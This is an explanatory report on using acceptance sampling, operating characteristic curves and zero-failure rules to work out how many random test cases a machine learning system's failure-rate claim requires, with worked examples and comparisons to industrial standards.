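# Acceptance sampling as a model for testing machine learning systems: how many random test cases a failure-rate claim requires

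## What is acceptance sampling, and how does it apply to a machine learning system?

Acceptance sampling is a method for deciding whether to accept a batch of goods by testing a random sample. An inspector counts the defective items in the sample and compares the count with a limit set beforehand. Factories, armies and food agencies use this method because testing every item often costs too much, takes too long or destroys the goods. The same reasoning applies to machine learning systems, whose developers and buyers often want to claim that a system fails in at most a small share of cases, such as 1%. This report covers how many random test cases such a claim requires and what else must be true for that number to be meaningful.

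### A lot of lamps

A buyer receives 1,000 lamps, each of which should reach a minimum brightness. The lamps form a lot, which *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) defines as a collection of pieces from one source that come up for inspection and acceptance together. A lamp below the minimum is a defect. If 10 of the lamps fall short, the lot is 1% defective, but the buyer doesn't know this and doesn't want to measure all 1,000 to find out.

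One of Dodge and Romig's plans for a lot of this size calls for a sample of 170 and allows two defects. To choose the sample, the buyer can number the lamps, mix 1,000 numbered chips in a bowl, draw 170 chips and take the lamps with those numbers. The buyer accepts the lot if at most two of the sampled lamps are too dim, and otherwise rejects it. (In Dodge and Romig's own procedure, somebody tests the other 830 lamps after a rejection and replaces the dim ones.) The pair (170, 2) is a sampling plan. In general, a plan is written (n, c), where n is the number of items to test and c, the acceptance number, is the largest number of defects allowed in the sample.

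The plan can make two kinds of error. It can accept a bad lot because the sample happens to contain too few of the defective lamps. A lot with 30 dim lamps, or 3%, still passes about one time in ten. This probability is the consumer's risk, and the 3% is the limit rate, the failure rate at which the plan should nearly always reject. The plan can also reject a good lot because the sample happens to contain too many. If the factory's lamps are on average only 0.45% defective, the plan rejects 4.2% of its lots. This 4.2% is the producer's risk, and the 0.45% is the acceptable rate, at which the plan should nearly always accept. The nearest industry term for the acceptable rate is the acceptance quality limit, or AQL. Lowering one risk raises the other unless the sample grows. A sample of only 75 lamps with no defects allowed would protect the buyer equally well, but it would reject 28.7% of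 those good lots.

The buyer uses the plan to decide whether to accept the lot, not to estimate its defect rate. Two dim lamps in 170 is 1.2%, but the buyer can't conclude from the plan that 1.2% of the lot is defective. Dodge and Romig use the count only to decide what to do next, and NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a chapter of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, includes the same warning under the heading "Important point".

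### Where the method came from

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where the idea of a limit rate with a stated consumer's risk dates from 1924. They set out the method in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929), aiming to protect the consumer at the least inspection expense. Its use spread during the Second World War. The US military applied it to bullets, which can't be shipped once they have been tested, and in 1942 Dodge and Romig completed a set of tables for Army Ordnance, according to the textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background*. After the war the military's tables became the standard MIL-STD-105, which went through revisions A to E and, according to *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* (2024), served as the basis for the ISO 2859 series of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The main part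 of that series is now *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), a third edition that replaced one from 1999. ISO lists maintenance, records and administrative procedures among the standard's uses.

### From lamps to a trained model

A machine learning system is built around a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, from a few thousand in small models to over a trillion in the largest. During training, a program runs the function on examples and changes the numbers step by step until the outputs fit. For example, a system might learn to label chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Its rule for choosing a label comes from the trained numbers rather than from an engineer's description of pneumonia, and nobody can tell from those numbers which future images it will mislabel.

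Testing the system on every possible image isn't feasible either. A grey image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^1,000,000 forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Nearly all of these are noise that no hospital will produce. Testing every image that a hospital will produce next year isn't feasible either, because those images don't exist yet and a doctor would have to determine the correct label for each one.

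A developer can state how often the system fails, but not which cases it will fail on. The failure rate, p, is the probability that the system fails on one case drawn at random from a stated population. The model may well give the same label every time it receives the same image, but which image it receives is random. The failure rate therefore depends on the population, so the same model can have a low failure rate at a hospital with sharp images and a higher one at a hospital with blurred images.

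In ISO's draft technical report ISO/DTR 24962, *Sampling-based conformity assessment*, the unit inspected when testing an AI classifier is the pair of an object and the class that the system assigned to it. The unit conforms if the classification is correct. The draft is mostly about using earlier evidence to plan a sample, but its scope covers any process whose outcomes are discrete physical or digital units, and it explicitly mentions AI-based classification. The report was still a draft in late August 2026, although ISO had registered the final text for formal approval on 28 April.

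An item is an X-ray together with the label the model gives it, not the X-ray or the model alone. For systems that write text or take actions, an item is likewise a pair, such as a question and its answer. The test is then whether the output is acceptable rather than correct, so someone has to define "acceptable."

| Acceptance sampling | Lamps | Machine learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One lamp | One test case: an input and the system's output, with a verdict on the output |
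| Defect | Too little light | A failure: an output that is not acceptable |
| Lot | The 1,000 lamps on offer | No exact counterpart; the nearest is the stated population of cases |
| Production process | The factory line | The trained model, with its settings |
| Inspector | A person with a light meter | A person or program that gives the verdict |
| Producer | The lamp maker | The developer or supplier |
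| Consumer | The buyer | A buyer, a regulator, or the developer's own release team |

The concept of a lot is hard to apply to a machine learning system. A lot of lamps is finite and already exists, while the cases that a model will meet are open-ended and mostly lie in the future. *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* distinguishes between the conformity of an item, a lot and the process that made the lot. A buyer of lamps cares about the lot, but a buyer of a model receives the process itself, as if the lamp maker had sold the machine instead of the lamps. This departs from the theory less than it may seem to. The usual calculation treats each test as an independent draw with a constant chance of failure (the binomial distribution), and ISO notes in the draft that this is, strictly speaking, more appropriate for the process than for the lot.

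A rejected model can't be fixed the way a rejected lot can, by sorting out the bad items and replacing them with good ones. The developer has to change the model, and a changed model is a new process. ISO's 2026 standard applies to lots from one producer and one process, so users have to apply it separately to each process.

The idea of a lot applies exactly to a batch of labelled training data. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applies acceptance sampling to the labels people attach to such data, with a finite batch of labelled examples as the lot and a wrong label as the defect. An expert checks a random subset, then accepts the batch or sends it back. Mistakes within one image tend to occur together, so Klie and colleagues recommend counting a whole image as the item rather than each box an annotator has drawn on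 it. The X-ray system has the same problem if several images come from one patient.

Producer and consumer are roles rather than kinds of organisation. Dodge and Romig allowed for one department of a factory to be the producer and the next department the consumer. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)*, which supports the international food standards of the Codex Alimentarius, treats a regulator as a producer when it vouches for exports and as a consumer when it checks imports. Often both sides test, and their results can differ by chance. If a plan accepts a given lot with probability P, the lot passes the producer's test and then fails the consumer's identical test with probability P × (1 − P), which is 25% when P is one half. The same calculation applies when a developer and a buyer test the same model with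 separate random samples, so contradictory results needn't mean that either of them made a mistake.

### Not all failures are equal

Industry sorts defects by severity and sets a separate limit for each class. A common scheme has critical, major and minor defects. For a lamp, these might be a live wire that a hand can touch, a bulb that doesn't light, and a scratch on the base. A buyer might tolerate no lamps with touchable live wires, 1% that don't light, and 4% with scratches. ISO's 2026 standard has clauses on classes of nonconformity and a "special reservation" for the critical ones. NIST quotes Dodge writing in 1942 about varying the amount and severity of inspection in direct relation to the importance of the characteristic.

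A single failure rate doesn't show any of this. Suppose that two X-ray systems each fail on 10 of 1,000 images, and that 100 of the images show pneumonia. The first system raises ten false alarms, so ten healthy patients get an unnecessary second look. The second misses ten cases of pneumonia, a tenth of the sick patients in the set. Both systems have a failure rate of 1%, but a hospital would not consider them equally good.

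The remedy, as in industry, is to make a separate claim, with its own limit, for each kind of failure. But FAO points out that the risk of wrongly rejecting a good product grows with the number of characteristics inspected. If three independent plans each have a producer's risk of 5%, a product at the acceptable rate on all three fails at least one of them about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). FAO suggests lowering the producer's risk in each plan, but only among similar characteristics.

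Sampling may be unsuitable for the worst class of defects. Dodge and Romig warn that vital characteristics may not be candidates for sampling where it is feasible to inspect every piece. For example, someone should check every lamp for live wires. Nobody can check all of a model's future outputs before release. The closest equivalent is for a person to review each output during use, such as a radiologist who looks at every image that the system has labelled.

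### Accepting a lot and declaring that it conforms

A system can pass the test without meeting the limit. Similarly, a lot with a defect rate above the agreed maximum does not conform, even if the buyer accepts it after checking a sample.

A lot can pass a sampling plan even when its defect rate is far above the plan's acceptable rate. One plan that FAO takes from the ISO 2859-1 tables samples 50 items, allows up to two defects and has an acceptable rate of 1.5%. A lot that is 1.5% defective passes at least 95% of the time, but a lot that is 10.3% defective still passes one time in ten. A seller can therefore truthfully advertise that a product "passed at 1.5%" under this plan, but the result falls far short of showing that at most 1.5% of the items are defective.

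Conformity assessment is the formal demonstration that a product meets specified requirements. FAO considers arguments for and against including acceptance sampling in it, and concludes that there is currently no definitive answer. The definition in JCGM 106, an international guide on measurement, is broad enough to include the inspection of lots, but ISO's guidelines *Statistical methods* (ISO 10576, 2022) describe the objectives of the two activities as "fundamentally different".

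According to FAO, the statisticians Holst, Thyregod and Wilrich hold that a sampling plan serves a transaction between two parties who both know the risks, whereas a declaration of conformity has to convince its users "beyond any reasonable doubt". ISO concludes that the chance of declaring a bad product good must be small, so producers have to accept a large chance that a product that only just conforms will not earn the declaration. A conformity assessment may also end without a conclusion, unlike a sampling plan, which always ends in acceptance or rejection.

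The dispute over terms may be fading, since the title of ISO's new draft includes both "sampling" and "conformity assessment", but the distinction matters a lot for machine learning. In a private purchase, a hospital that wants a failure rate of 1% but would accept 2% can reasonably make 1% the acceptable rate. A developer who tells the public that a system fails in at most 1% of cases is making a declaration, so 1% has to be the limit rate, with a small consumer's risk.

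### What the translation assumes

ISO's *Guidance on the selection and usage of acceptance sampling systems* (2007) assumes that an inspector can tell the items of a lot apart, that each has an equal chance of entering the sample, and that each either conforms or doesn't. For a machine learning system, the full list is longer:

- The claim names a definite population of cases.
- The tester draws the test cases at random from that population.
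- The draws are independent of one another.
- Every output is either acceptable or not, and the verdict on it is correct.
- All failures that count towards one limit are about equally serious.
- The developer has not used the test cases to build, adjust or select the system.
- The parties fix the plan before the test and run it once.
- After release, the system and the mix of cases it receives stay as they were in the test.

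## How does a sampling plan turn a failure-rate claim into a number of tests?

If a developer claims that the X-ray system fails in at most 1% of cases, the limit rate is 1%. Suppose that all the assumptions listed above hold and that the consumer's risk is 5%, meaning that a system with a true failure rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing. The number of tests the developer needs then depends on how much better than 1% the system really is. For a 95% chance of passing, a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% needs 628 tests, and a system with a rate of 0.5% needs 3,137.

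### The chance of passing

Under the plan (628, 2), a system passes if it fails on at most two of 628 random test cases. If the system fails on each case with probability p, the chance that it fails on two particular cases and gets the other 626 right is p² × (1 − p)^626. There are 628 × 627 / 2 = 196,878 ways to pick the two cases, so the chance of exactly two failures is 196,878 × p² × (1 − p)^626. At p = 1% this comes to 3.65%. The same reasoning gives 1.15% for exactly one failure and 0.18% for none. The system passes in all three cases, so its chance of passing is their sum, 4.98%.

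NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the general formula for a plan (n, c), where d is the number of failures:

P(accept) = sum, for d = 0 to c, of [n! / (d! (n − d)!)] × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

The terms of the sum come from the binomial distribution. Calculating P(accept) for many values of p gives the plan's operating characteristic curve, or OC curve. For (628, 2), some of the points are:

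| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.25% | 79.1% |
| 0.5% | 39.2% |
| 0.75% | 15.0% |
| 1% | 5.0% |
| 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 0.03% |

The curve starts at 100% for a system that never fails and stays almost flat at first, then drops steeply, falling through 50% at a failure rate of about 0.43%, and flattens as it approaches zero. An ideal plan would pass every system with a failure rate below 1% and fail every system above it, so its curve would drop vertically at 1%. According to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a buyer gets that curve only by inspecting every item in the lot, which nobody can do with a model's future cases.

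The term "operating characteristic" is older than its use in statistics. Bell Laboratories had "probability of acceptance curves" in the 1920s. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* credits the term to Colonel H. H. Zornig, who wasn't a statistician and ran the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories just before the Second World War.

### Two points fix the plan

To choose a plan, the parties set two requirements for the curve. A system that fails at the limit rate, here 1%, may pass at most 5% of the time, which is the consumer's risk. A system that fails at the acceptable rate, say 0.1%, must pass at least 95% of the time, which keeps the producer's risk to 5%. The parties then solve these two conditions for n and c. NIST points out that the equations have no simple, direct solution, but a short computer search finds values that work.

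The search goes through the acceptance numbers in order. With no failures allowed, the consumer's risk falls below 5% at 299 tests, but a system at 0.1% would then fail the test 26% of the time. With one failure allowed, the developer needs 473 tests and the producer's risk is 8.2%, still too high. With two, it's 628 tests and 2.6%, and the search stops. The same search for two other acceptable rates gives:

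| Acceptable rate | Tests (n) | Failures allowed (c) | c as a share of n | Producer's risk | Consumer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 628 | 2 | 0.32% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.25% | 1,182 | 6 | 0.51% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| 0.5% | 3,137 | 22 | 0.70% | 4.9% | 5.0% |

The producer's risks aren't exactly 5% because c has to be a whole number. For the second row, a plan with 1,049 tests and five allowed failures would have a producer's risk of 5.05%, so a developer who accepts that risk could run 133 fewer tests.

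To pass, a system must fail clearly less than 1% of the test cases. Even the plan with 3,137 tests allows it to fail at most 0.7% of them. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and counts ten failures, that does not establish a failure rate of "at most 1%", because a system with a true rate somewhat above 1% would often do as well.

The 5% figures are choices. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10% as standard. Accepting a 10% consumer's risk would cut the first plan from 628 tests to 531.

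### Why a better system needs fewer tests

All three plans protect the public equally well against a system that fails 1% of the time. The extra tests in the larger plans only help the developer. A system with a true rate of 0.5% passes the 628-test plan 39% of the time, the 1,182-test plan 62% of the time and the 3,137-test plan 95% of the time. So the developer has to guess the true rate before choosing a plan. If the guess is too optimistic, the system is less likely to pass, but the claim is no weaker if it does.

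Many tests are needed because the number of failures varies by chance. In 628 tests, a system with a 0.5% failure rate fails about 3.1 times on average, and one with a 1% rate fails about 6.3 times. The standard deviations are about 1.8 and 2.5, so four or five failures could easily come from either system. In 3,137 tests, the averages are 15.7 and 31.4, and the standard deviations are 4.0 and 5.6. The averages are five times as large, but the standard deviations have only slightly more than doubled, so a cut-off between the averages can separate the two systems more reliably.

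This reasoning also leads to a formula. For risks of 5%, the cut-off should be about 1.645 standard deviations above the average count at the acceptable rate, and as far below the average count at the limit rate. (The 1.645 comes from the bell-shaped normal distribution, which has 5% of its area beyond that point.) The two averages therefore have to be far enough apart to fit both distances. Writing p₁ for the acceptable rate and p₂ for the limit rate, and solving for n, gives:

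n ≥ (z_P √(p₁(1 − p₁)) + z_C √(p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z_P and z_C are the numbers of standard deviations for the producer's and the consumer's risk, both 1.645 in this example. Wiesbrock (2026) gives this formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report on testing AI systems such as obstacle detection for trains. The report applies it to a system whose true failure rate is expected to be about half the limit, as in the third row of the table. For that row, the formula gives 3,129 tests, only eight fewer than the exact answer.

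The formula is less accurate when failures are few, because the normal distribution then approximates the binomial poorly. For an acceptable rate of 0.25% it gives 1,075 tests, when the exact number is 1,182, and for 0.1% it gives 575, when the exact number is 628. With 575 tests, no acceptance number keeps both risks within their limits. Allowing two failures makes the consumer's risk 7.3%, and allowing one makes the producer's risk 11.4%. The formula is good for a first estimate, but the developer should then check the plan with the binomial sum.

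Because of the denominator, the number of tests grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tests. With the limit still at 1%, an acceptable rate of 0.8% requires about 24,000 tests, and 0.9% requires about 102,000. *Attribute Sampling Plans* has an example with a lot of 500 items, an acceptable rate of 5% and a consumer's risk of 20%. Lowering the limit rate from 15% to 8% in that example raises the sample from 51 items to 226, nearly half the lot.

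For small failure rates, the ratio of the limit rate to the acceptable rate determines c. The lecture notes *Acceptance Sampling* reprint a 1949 table by F. E. Grubbs that uses this shortcut, for a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%. A plan must allow two failures when the ratio is 6.5 and fifteen when it is 2.12, but none when it is 45. The user reads off c, then divides a second number in the table by the limit rate to get n. Dividing both rates by ten therefore leaves c unchanged and multiplies the number of tests by about ten. For example, a plan with a limit of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.01% still allows two failures, but requires 6,294 tests.

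Wiesbrock also gives a simpler formula, for estimating a failure rate to within a margin d at a chosen level of confidence:

n ≥ (z / d)² × p̂

In this formula p̂ is the failure rate expected in the test, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The system passes if the measured rate is below the limit minus d. Suppose the limit is 1%, the margin d is 0.5 percentage points and the expected rate is 0.5%. The formula gives 769 tests, far fewer than 3,137, and the system passes with at most three failures. The consumer's risk is close to 5%, but the formula has no term for the producer's risk. A developer who uses it to plan a release test would therefore have only a 46% chance of passing with a system whose true failure rate is 0.5%.

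### Which error is alpha?

Acceptance sampling is a form of hypothesis testing. In a hypothesis test, a statistician starts from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the data would be improbable under it. The probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis (a type I error) is α, and the probability of keeping a false one (a type II error) is β. Whether α or β is the producer's risk depends on the null hypothesis.

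In *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, a white paper from the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA, Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) start by assuming that the system isn't good enough. In their example, a classifier has to be more than 90% accurate and gets 94% of the test cases right. The tester then calculates the probability that a system with an accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least this well by luck. This probability is 11.7% for 94 correct answers out of 100 and 3.2% for 188 out of 200. With α set at 5%, the tester can therefore conclude that the system meets the requirement after 200 cases but not after 100, although the measured accuracy is the same.

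In the example's sampling plans, the limit rate is 10% and α is the consumer's risk. The first plan, (100, 4), allows at most four failures in 100 test cases. The classifier had six, so it was rejected. The second plan, (200, 12), allows at most 12 failures in 200 cases, and the classifier passed with exactly 12.

In the example, 200 cases are enough for the result but not for planning, because a classifier whose true accuracy is 94% won't always score 94%. It passes the 100-case test 28% of the time and the 200-case test 58% of the time. To give it a 95% chance of passing, the tester needs about 490 cases. A tester who can still choose the number of cases can control both errors, which is the purpose of picking two points on the OC curve. Schweighofer and colleagues write that controlling both is impossible because lowering α raises β, but that is true only when the number of cases is fixed.

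NIST uses α for the producer's risk, so the null hypothesis is in effect that the lot is good. Wiesbrock also uses α this way. But an earlier paper, *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024), states that a test should reject a false quality claim at least (1 − α) of the time, which makes α the consumer's risk.

The mix-up does no harm when both risks are 5%, but researchers often set α to 5% and β to 20%. With a limit of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, the plan then requires about 1,990 tests if α is the consumer's risk and about 1,600 if it's the producer's. With 1,600 tests, one in five systems at the limit rate would pass, but a reader who sees "α = 5%" in the report could easily think only one in twenty would. It's safer to leave out the Greek letters and write "a system that fails 1% of the time would pass this test 5%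 of the time".

Wiesbrock and Großmann also give a worked example, but recalculation doesn't confirm its number of tests. A developer claims a failure rate of 5%, give or take 0.5 percentage points, and both risks are 20%. They conclude that the tester needs at least 9,326 tests and can allow at most 513 failures. With 5% as the acceptable rate and 5.5% as the limit rate, the normal approximation gives about 5,600 tests for a one-sided test and about 8,900 for a two-sided test, which would also reject the claim for too few failures. The one-sided number is the relevant one because a system that fails less often than claimed is not a problem.

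The acceptance number is the more serious problem, because 513 is 5.5% of 9,326. A system at the limit rate will fail about 513 times on average, so it will pass about half the time rather than 20% of the time. Reducing the consumer's risk to 20% with 9,326 tests requires an acceptance number of 493. Whatever the number of tests, keeping the risk at 20% requires an acceptance number below the number of failures expected at the limit rate.

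### Finite lots and endless streams

For a finite lot the binomial formula isn't quite right, since each item that the inspector takes out changes the mix of those left. If a lot of N items contains D defective ones, the exact chance of acceptance comes from the hypergeometric distribution:

P(accept) = sum, for d = 0 to c, of C(D, d) × C(N − D, n − d) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items out of N. The formula divides the number of samples that contain d defective items by the number of possible samples.

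The difference is usually small. *Statistical Quality Control* compares plans that sample 20 items and allow no defects. A lot of 1,000 items with 5% defective passes 35.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for an infinite lot. The book recommends calculating as if the lot were infinite unless the sample is a large part of the actual lot.

Machine learning tests can also involve finite lots. Suppose a hospital runs the X-ray system once over an archive of 10,000 images and only wants to know whether those labels are good. If 100 of them are wrong, the plan (628, 2) accepts the archive 4.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% under the binomial formula. For an archive of 1,000 images with ten wrong labels, 506 checks with two failures allowed are enough to bring the chance of acceptance below 5%. The binomial numbers still apply to a claim about images the hospital will take in future, because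 those images don't form a finite lot.

The protection a sampling plan gives depends on the number of items tested and hardly at all on the share of the population they make up. *Statistical Quality Control* describes how factories used to inspect a fixed share of every lot, such as 10%, in the mistaken belief that this gave constant protection. If no defects are allowed in the sample, a lot of 50 with 4% defective passes 81% of the time when the inspector tests five items, but a lot of 1,000 with the same defect rate passes less than 2% of the time when the inspector tests 100. The 628 tests are therefore as informative about a system that will see a billion images as about one that will see a million, as long as the cases are random draws from the population in the claim.

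### When a sample says nothing about the rest

Sampling from a lot is pointless when the process that produced it has a constant defect rate and the inspector knows that rate. In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood showed that the sample then carries no information about the rest of the lot.

Suppose that each lamp a factory makes has a 1% chance of being dim, independently of the others. A buyer samples 170 lamps from a lot of 1,000. Each of the other 830 still has a 1% chance of being dim, so the buyer should expect 8.3 dim lamps among them whether the sample contained none or five. Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2021), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, use the same fact in their model of lots, that the number of defects in the sample and the number in the remainder are independent given the rate.

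An example in *Statistical Quality Control* shows how sampling can waste lots without selecting better ones. A process produces 4% defective items in lots of 50. An inspector tests five items from each lot and rejects the lot if any of them is defective, which leads to the rejection of 18.5% of the lots. The accepted lots are 3.6% defective, but only because each includes five items that the inspector has found to be good. The other 45 are 4% defective on average, and so are the untested items in the rejected lots.

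A fixed model that receives a steady mix of cases has a constant failure rate, as the lamps do, but testing it is still useful because nobody knows the rate. The lamp buyer already knows the rate and would learn nothing about it from testing. If the X-ray system's rate is p, it fails on the next image with probability p regardless of the first 628 results. But those results are evidence about p, so they help predict how often the system will fail on future images.

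Göb and colleagues show how to update an estimate of the failure rate p from test results. Before testing, the tester describes what is known about p with a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves for an unknown proportion, set by two parameters a and b. After y failures in n tests, the parameters become a + y and b + n − y. If the tester starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then a = b = 1 and the expected failure rate is 50%. After 628 tests with two failures, the expected rate is 0.48%, and the probability that the true rate is at most 1% is about 95%.

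The 95% depends on the starting distribution and shouldn't be confused with the consumer's risk of 5%, which is the chance that a system passes if its failure rate is at the limit. The buyer of a system that has passed would rather know the chance that its failure rate is above the limit. Göb and colleagues point out that ISO's vocabulary for acceptance sampling defines risk in the first way and the measurement guide JCGM 106 in the second, and they regard the definitions as complementary. The first is useful for designing a plan, because the parties can say beforehand which failure rates would be intolerable. Once the result is in, the second becomes useful, but someone has to supply the starting distribution.

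The consumer's risk can differ greatly from the share of accepted systems that are bad. Suppose a buyer tests 100 systems with the plan (628, 2), and 90 of them fail just over 1% of the time while the other ten fail 0.1% of the time. About 4.5 of the 90 bad systems pass, and so do 9.7 of the ten good ones. Nearly a third of the accepted systems are therefore bad, even though the consumer's risk is 5%.

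## What does a test with no failures prove?

If the X-ray system gets all 299 random test cases right, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of cases. No smaller test supports that claim, which makes zero-failure plans attractive. But good systems often fail these tests, and it's easy to read too much into a clean result.

### The zero-failure rule

When a plan allows no failures, the binomial sum has only one term. The system passes if it gets all n cases right, and the chance of that is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1%, a system gets 100 cases in a row right 36.6% of the time and 299 in a row 4.95% of the time. To keep the consumer's risk at or below a chosen level, the parties need

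(1 − p)^n ≤ risk

where p is the limit rate. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(risk) / ln(1 − p)

The confidence level is one minus the risk, so a risk of 5% corresponds to 95% confidence. Rounded up to whole tests, the rule gives:

| Limit rate | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 919 |
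| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Lowering the failure-rate limit by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many tests, but raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, and ln(0.05) is −2.996. At 95% confidence, n is therefore roughly 3/p, which is known as the rule of three. At 99% confidence, n is roughly 4.6/p. Conversely, after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The approximation is slightly conservative, giving 30% instead of 25.9% after ten failure-free tests and 3% instead of 2.95% after 100.

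Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. A small trial can be enough when the limit is high. Carter and Woolson (2004) give an example in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*. The cancer drug cisplatin causes lasting hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive a protective therapy as well and none of them loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the therapy is below 31%.

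The rule is also used for safety-critical software. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss a program that has to shut down a nuclear reactor in response to certain sensor readings. The target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands, and the program had to handle 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence. Allowing no failures suited this case because the regulator would not accept a program with a known fault, even if its failure rate met the target. For a target of one in 10,000, Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives the requirement as about 46,000 demands without a failure. He reports that engineers ran such a test for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England.

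### Allowing a few failures

A developer who expects an occasional failure can choose a larger plan. For a limit rate of 1%, the numbers are:

| Failures allowed | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 | 473 | 662 |
| 2 | 628 | 838 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,001 |
| 4 | 913 | 1,157 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 1,307 |

The parties have to choose a row before the test starts. A developer who runs 299 tests, sees one failure and continues to 473 gets two chances to pass, which raises the consumer's risk from 5% to 7.6%.

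If the number of tests is already fixed, the tester can instead calculate an upper confidence bound from the number of failures. The statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the standard method in 1934. For x failures in n tests, their one-sided 95% bound is the failure rate p_U at which a system would have only a 5% chance of failing x times or fewer:

sum, for j = 0 to x, of C(n, j) × p_U^j × (1 − p_U)^(n − j) = 0.05

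The bound comes from the formula for the chance of passing, solved for the failure rate instead of the number of tests. A plan with a 5% consumer's risk therefore accepts a system exactly when the bound is no higher than the limit. After 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.30% with no failures, 0.63% with two, 0.91% with four and 1.05% with five. Ten failures in 1,000 tests give a measured rate of 1% but a bound of 1.69%.

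Clopper and Pearson's interval usually has both a lower and an upper limit, with a 2.5% risk at each end. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, point out that this two-sided interval is too long when there are no failures. The lower limit is then zero, so a "95%" interval has 97.5% confidence. After 299 clean tests the upper limit is 1.23%, and a developer who relies on it needs 368 clean tests to bring it down to 1%.

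*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with many allowed failures. A vehicle has to recognise stop signs on public streets in Germany, and the test must show with 99.99% confidence that it misses at most 0.2% of them. With 100,000 test images, all of which show a stop sign, the paper's limit is fewer than 149 misses. (The binomial sum allows exactly 149, so the paper's limit is off by one.) A system that only just met the target would miss about 200. The limit is much lower because the required confidence is so high, and at 95% the tester could allow about 176 misses. If one label in 1,000 may be wrong, the number of misses has to stay below 64.

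A zero-failure plan with the same target and confidence needs only 4,601 images. But a system that misses 0.1% of stop signs, half the permitted rate, would pass only 1% of the time. On 100,000 images it would miss about 100 and almost certainly pass.

### Why good systems fail

The first three plans for a limit of 1% at 95% confidence differ in how often they accept a system that is better than required:

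| True failure rate | Passes (299, 0) | Passes (473, 1) | Passes (628, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 0.1% | 74.1% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| 0.25% | 47.3% | 66.9% | 79.1% |
| 0.5% | 22.3% | 31.5% | 39.2% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% fails the 299-case test about one time in four, and one with a rate of 0.5% fails nearly four times in five. The OC curve of a zero-failure plan has no flat part at the start, because even a small failure rate creates an appreciable chance of at least one failure in 299 cases. To pass 95% of the time, a system needs a true rate of about 0.017%, or 1/58 of the limit.

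A developer who sees one failure in 299 tests hasn't shown that the system fails at most 1% of the time, but this result isn't good evidence that it fails more often than that.

A zero-failure test does reject bad systems quickly, because the tester can stop at the first failure. The test takes 95 cases on average for a system with a failure rate of 1%, and 20 for one with a rate of 5%. The plan makes sense if the developer expects a rate far below the limit, or would have to fix any failure anyway, as with the reactor software.

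### What 95% confidence means

The 95% is how often the method works, not the probability that a particular result is right. Suppose many testers each draw 299 new random cases, run the same system on them and calculate the one-sided bound. At most 5% of the testers get a bound below the true failure rate. If the true rate is 1.5%, about 1.1% of them see no failures and wrongly report "at most 1%", while the rest get a bound above 1.5%. If the true rate is 0.5%, none of them gets a bound that is too low, because 299 tests can't produce a bound much below 1%.

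A 95% confidence level describes how often the testing method gives a correct bound over many tests, which a tester can state before seeing the data. It doesn't give the probability, after one clean test, that the failure rate is at most 1%. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls confusing the two the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy". *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* adds that even the long-run 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct.

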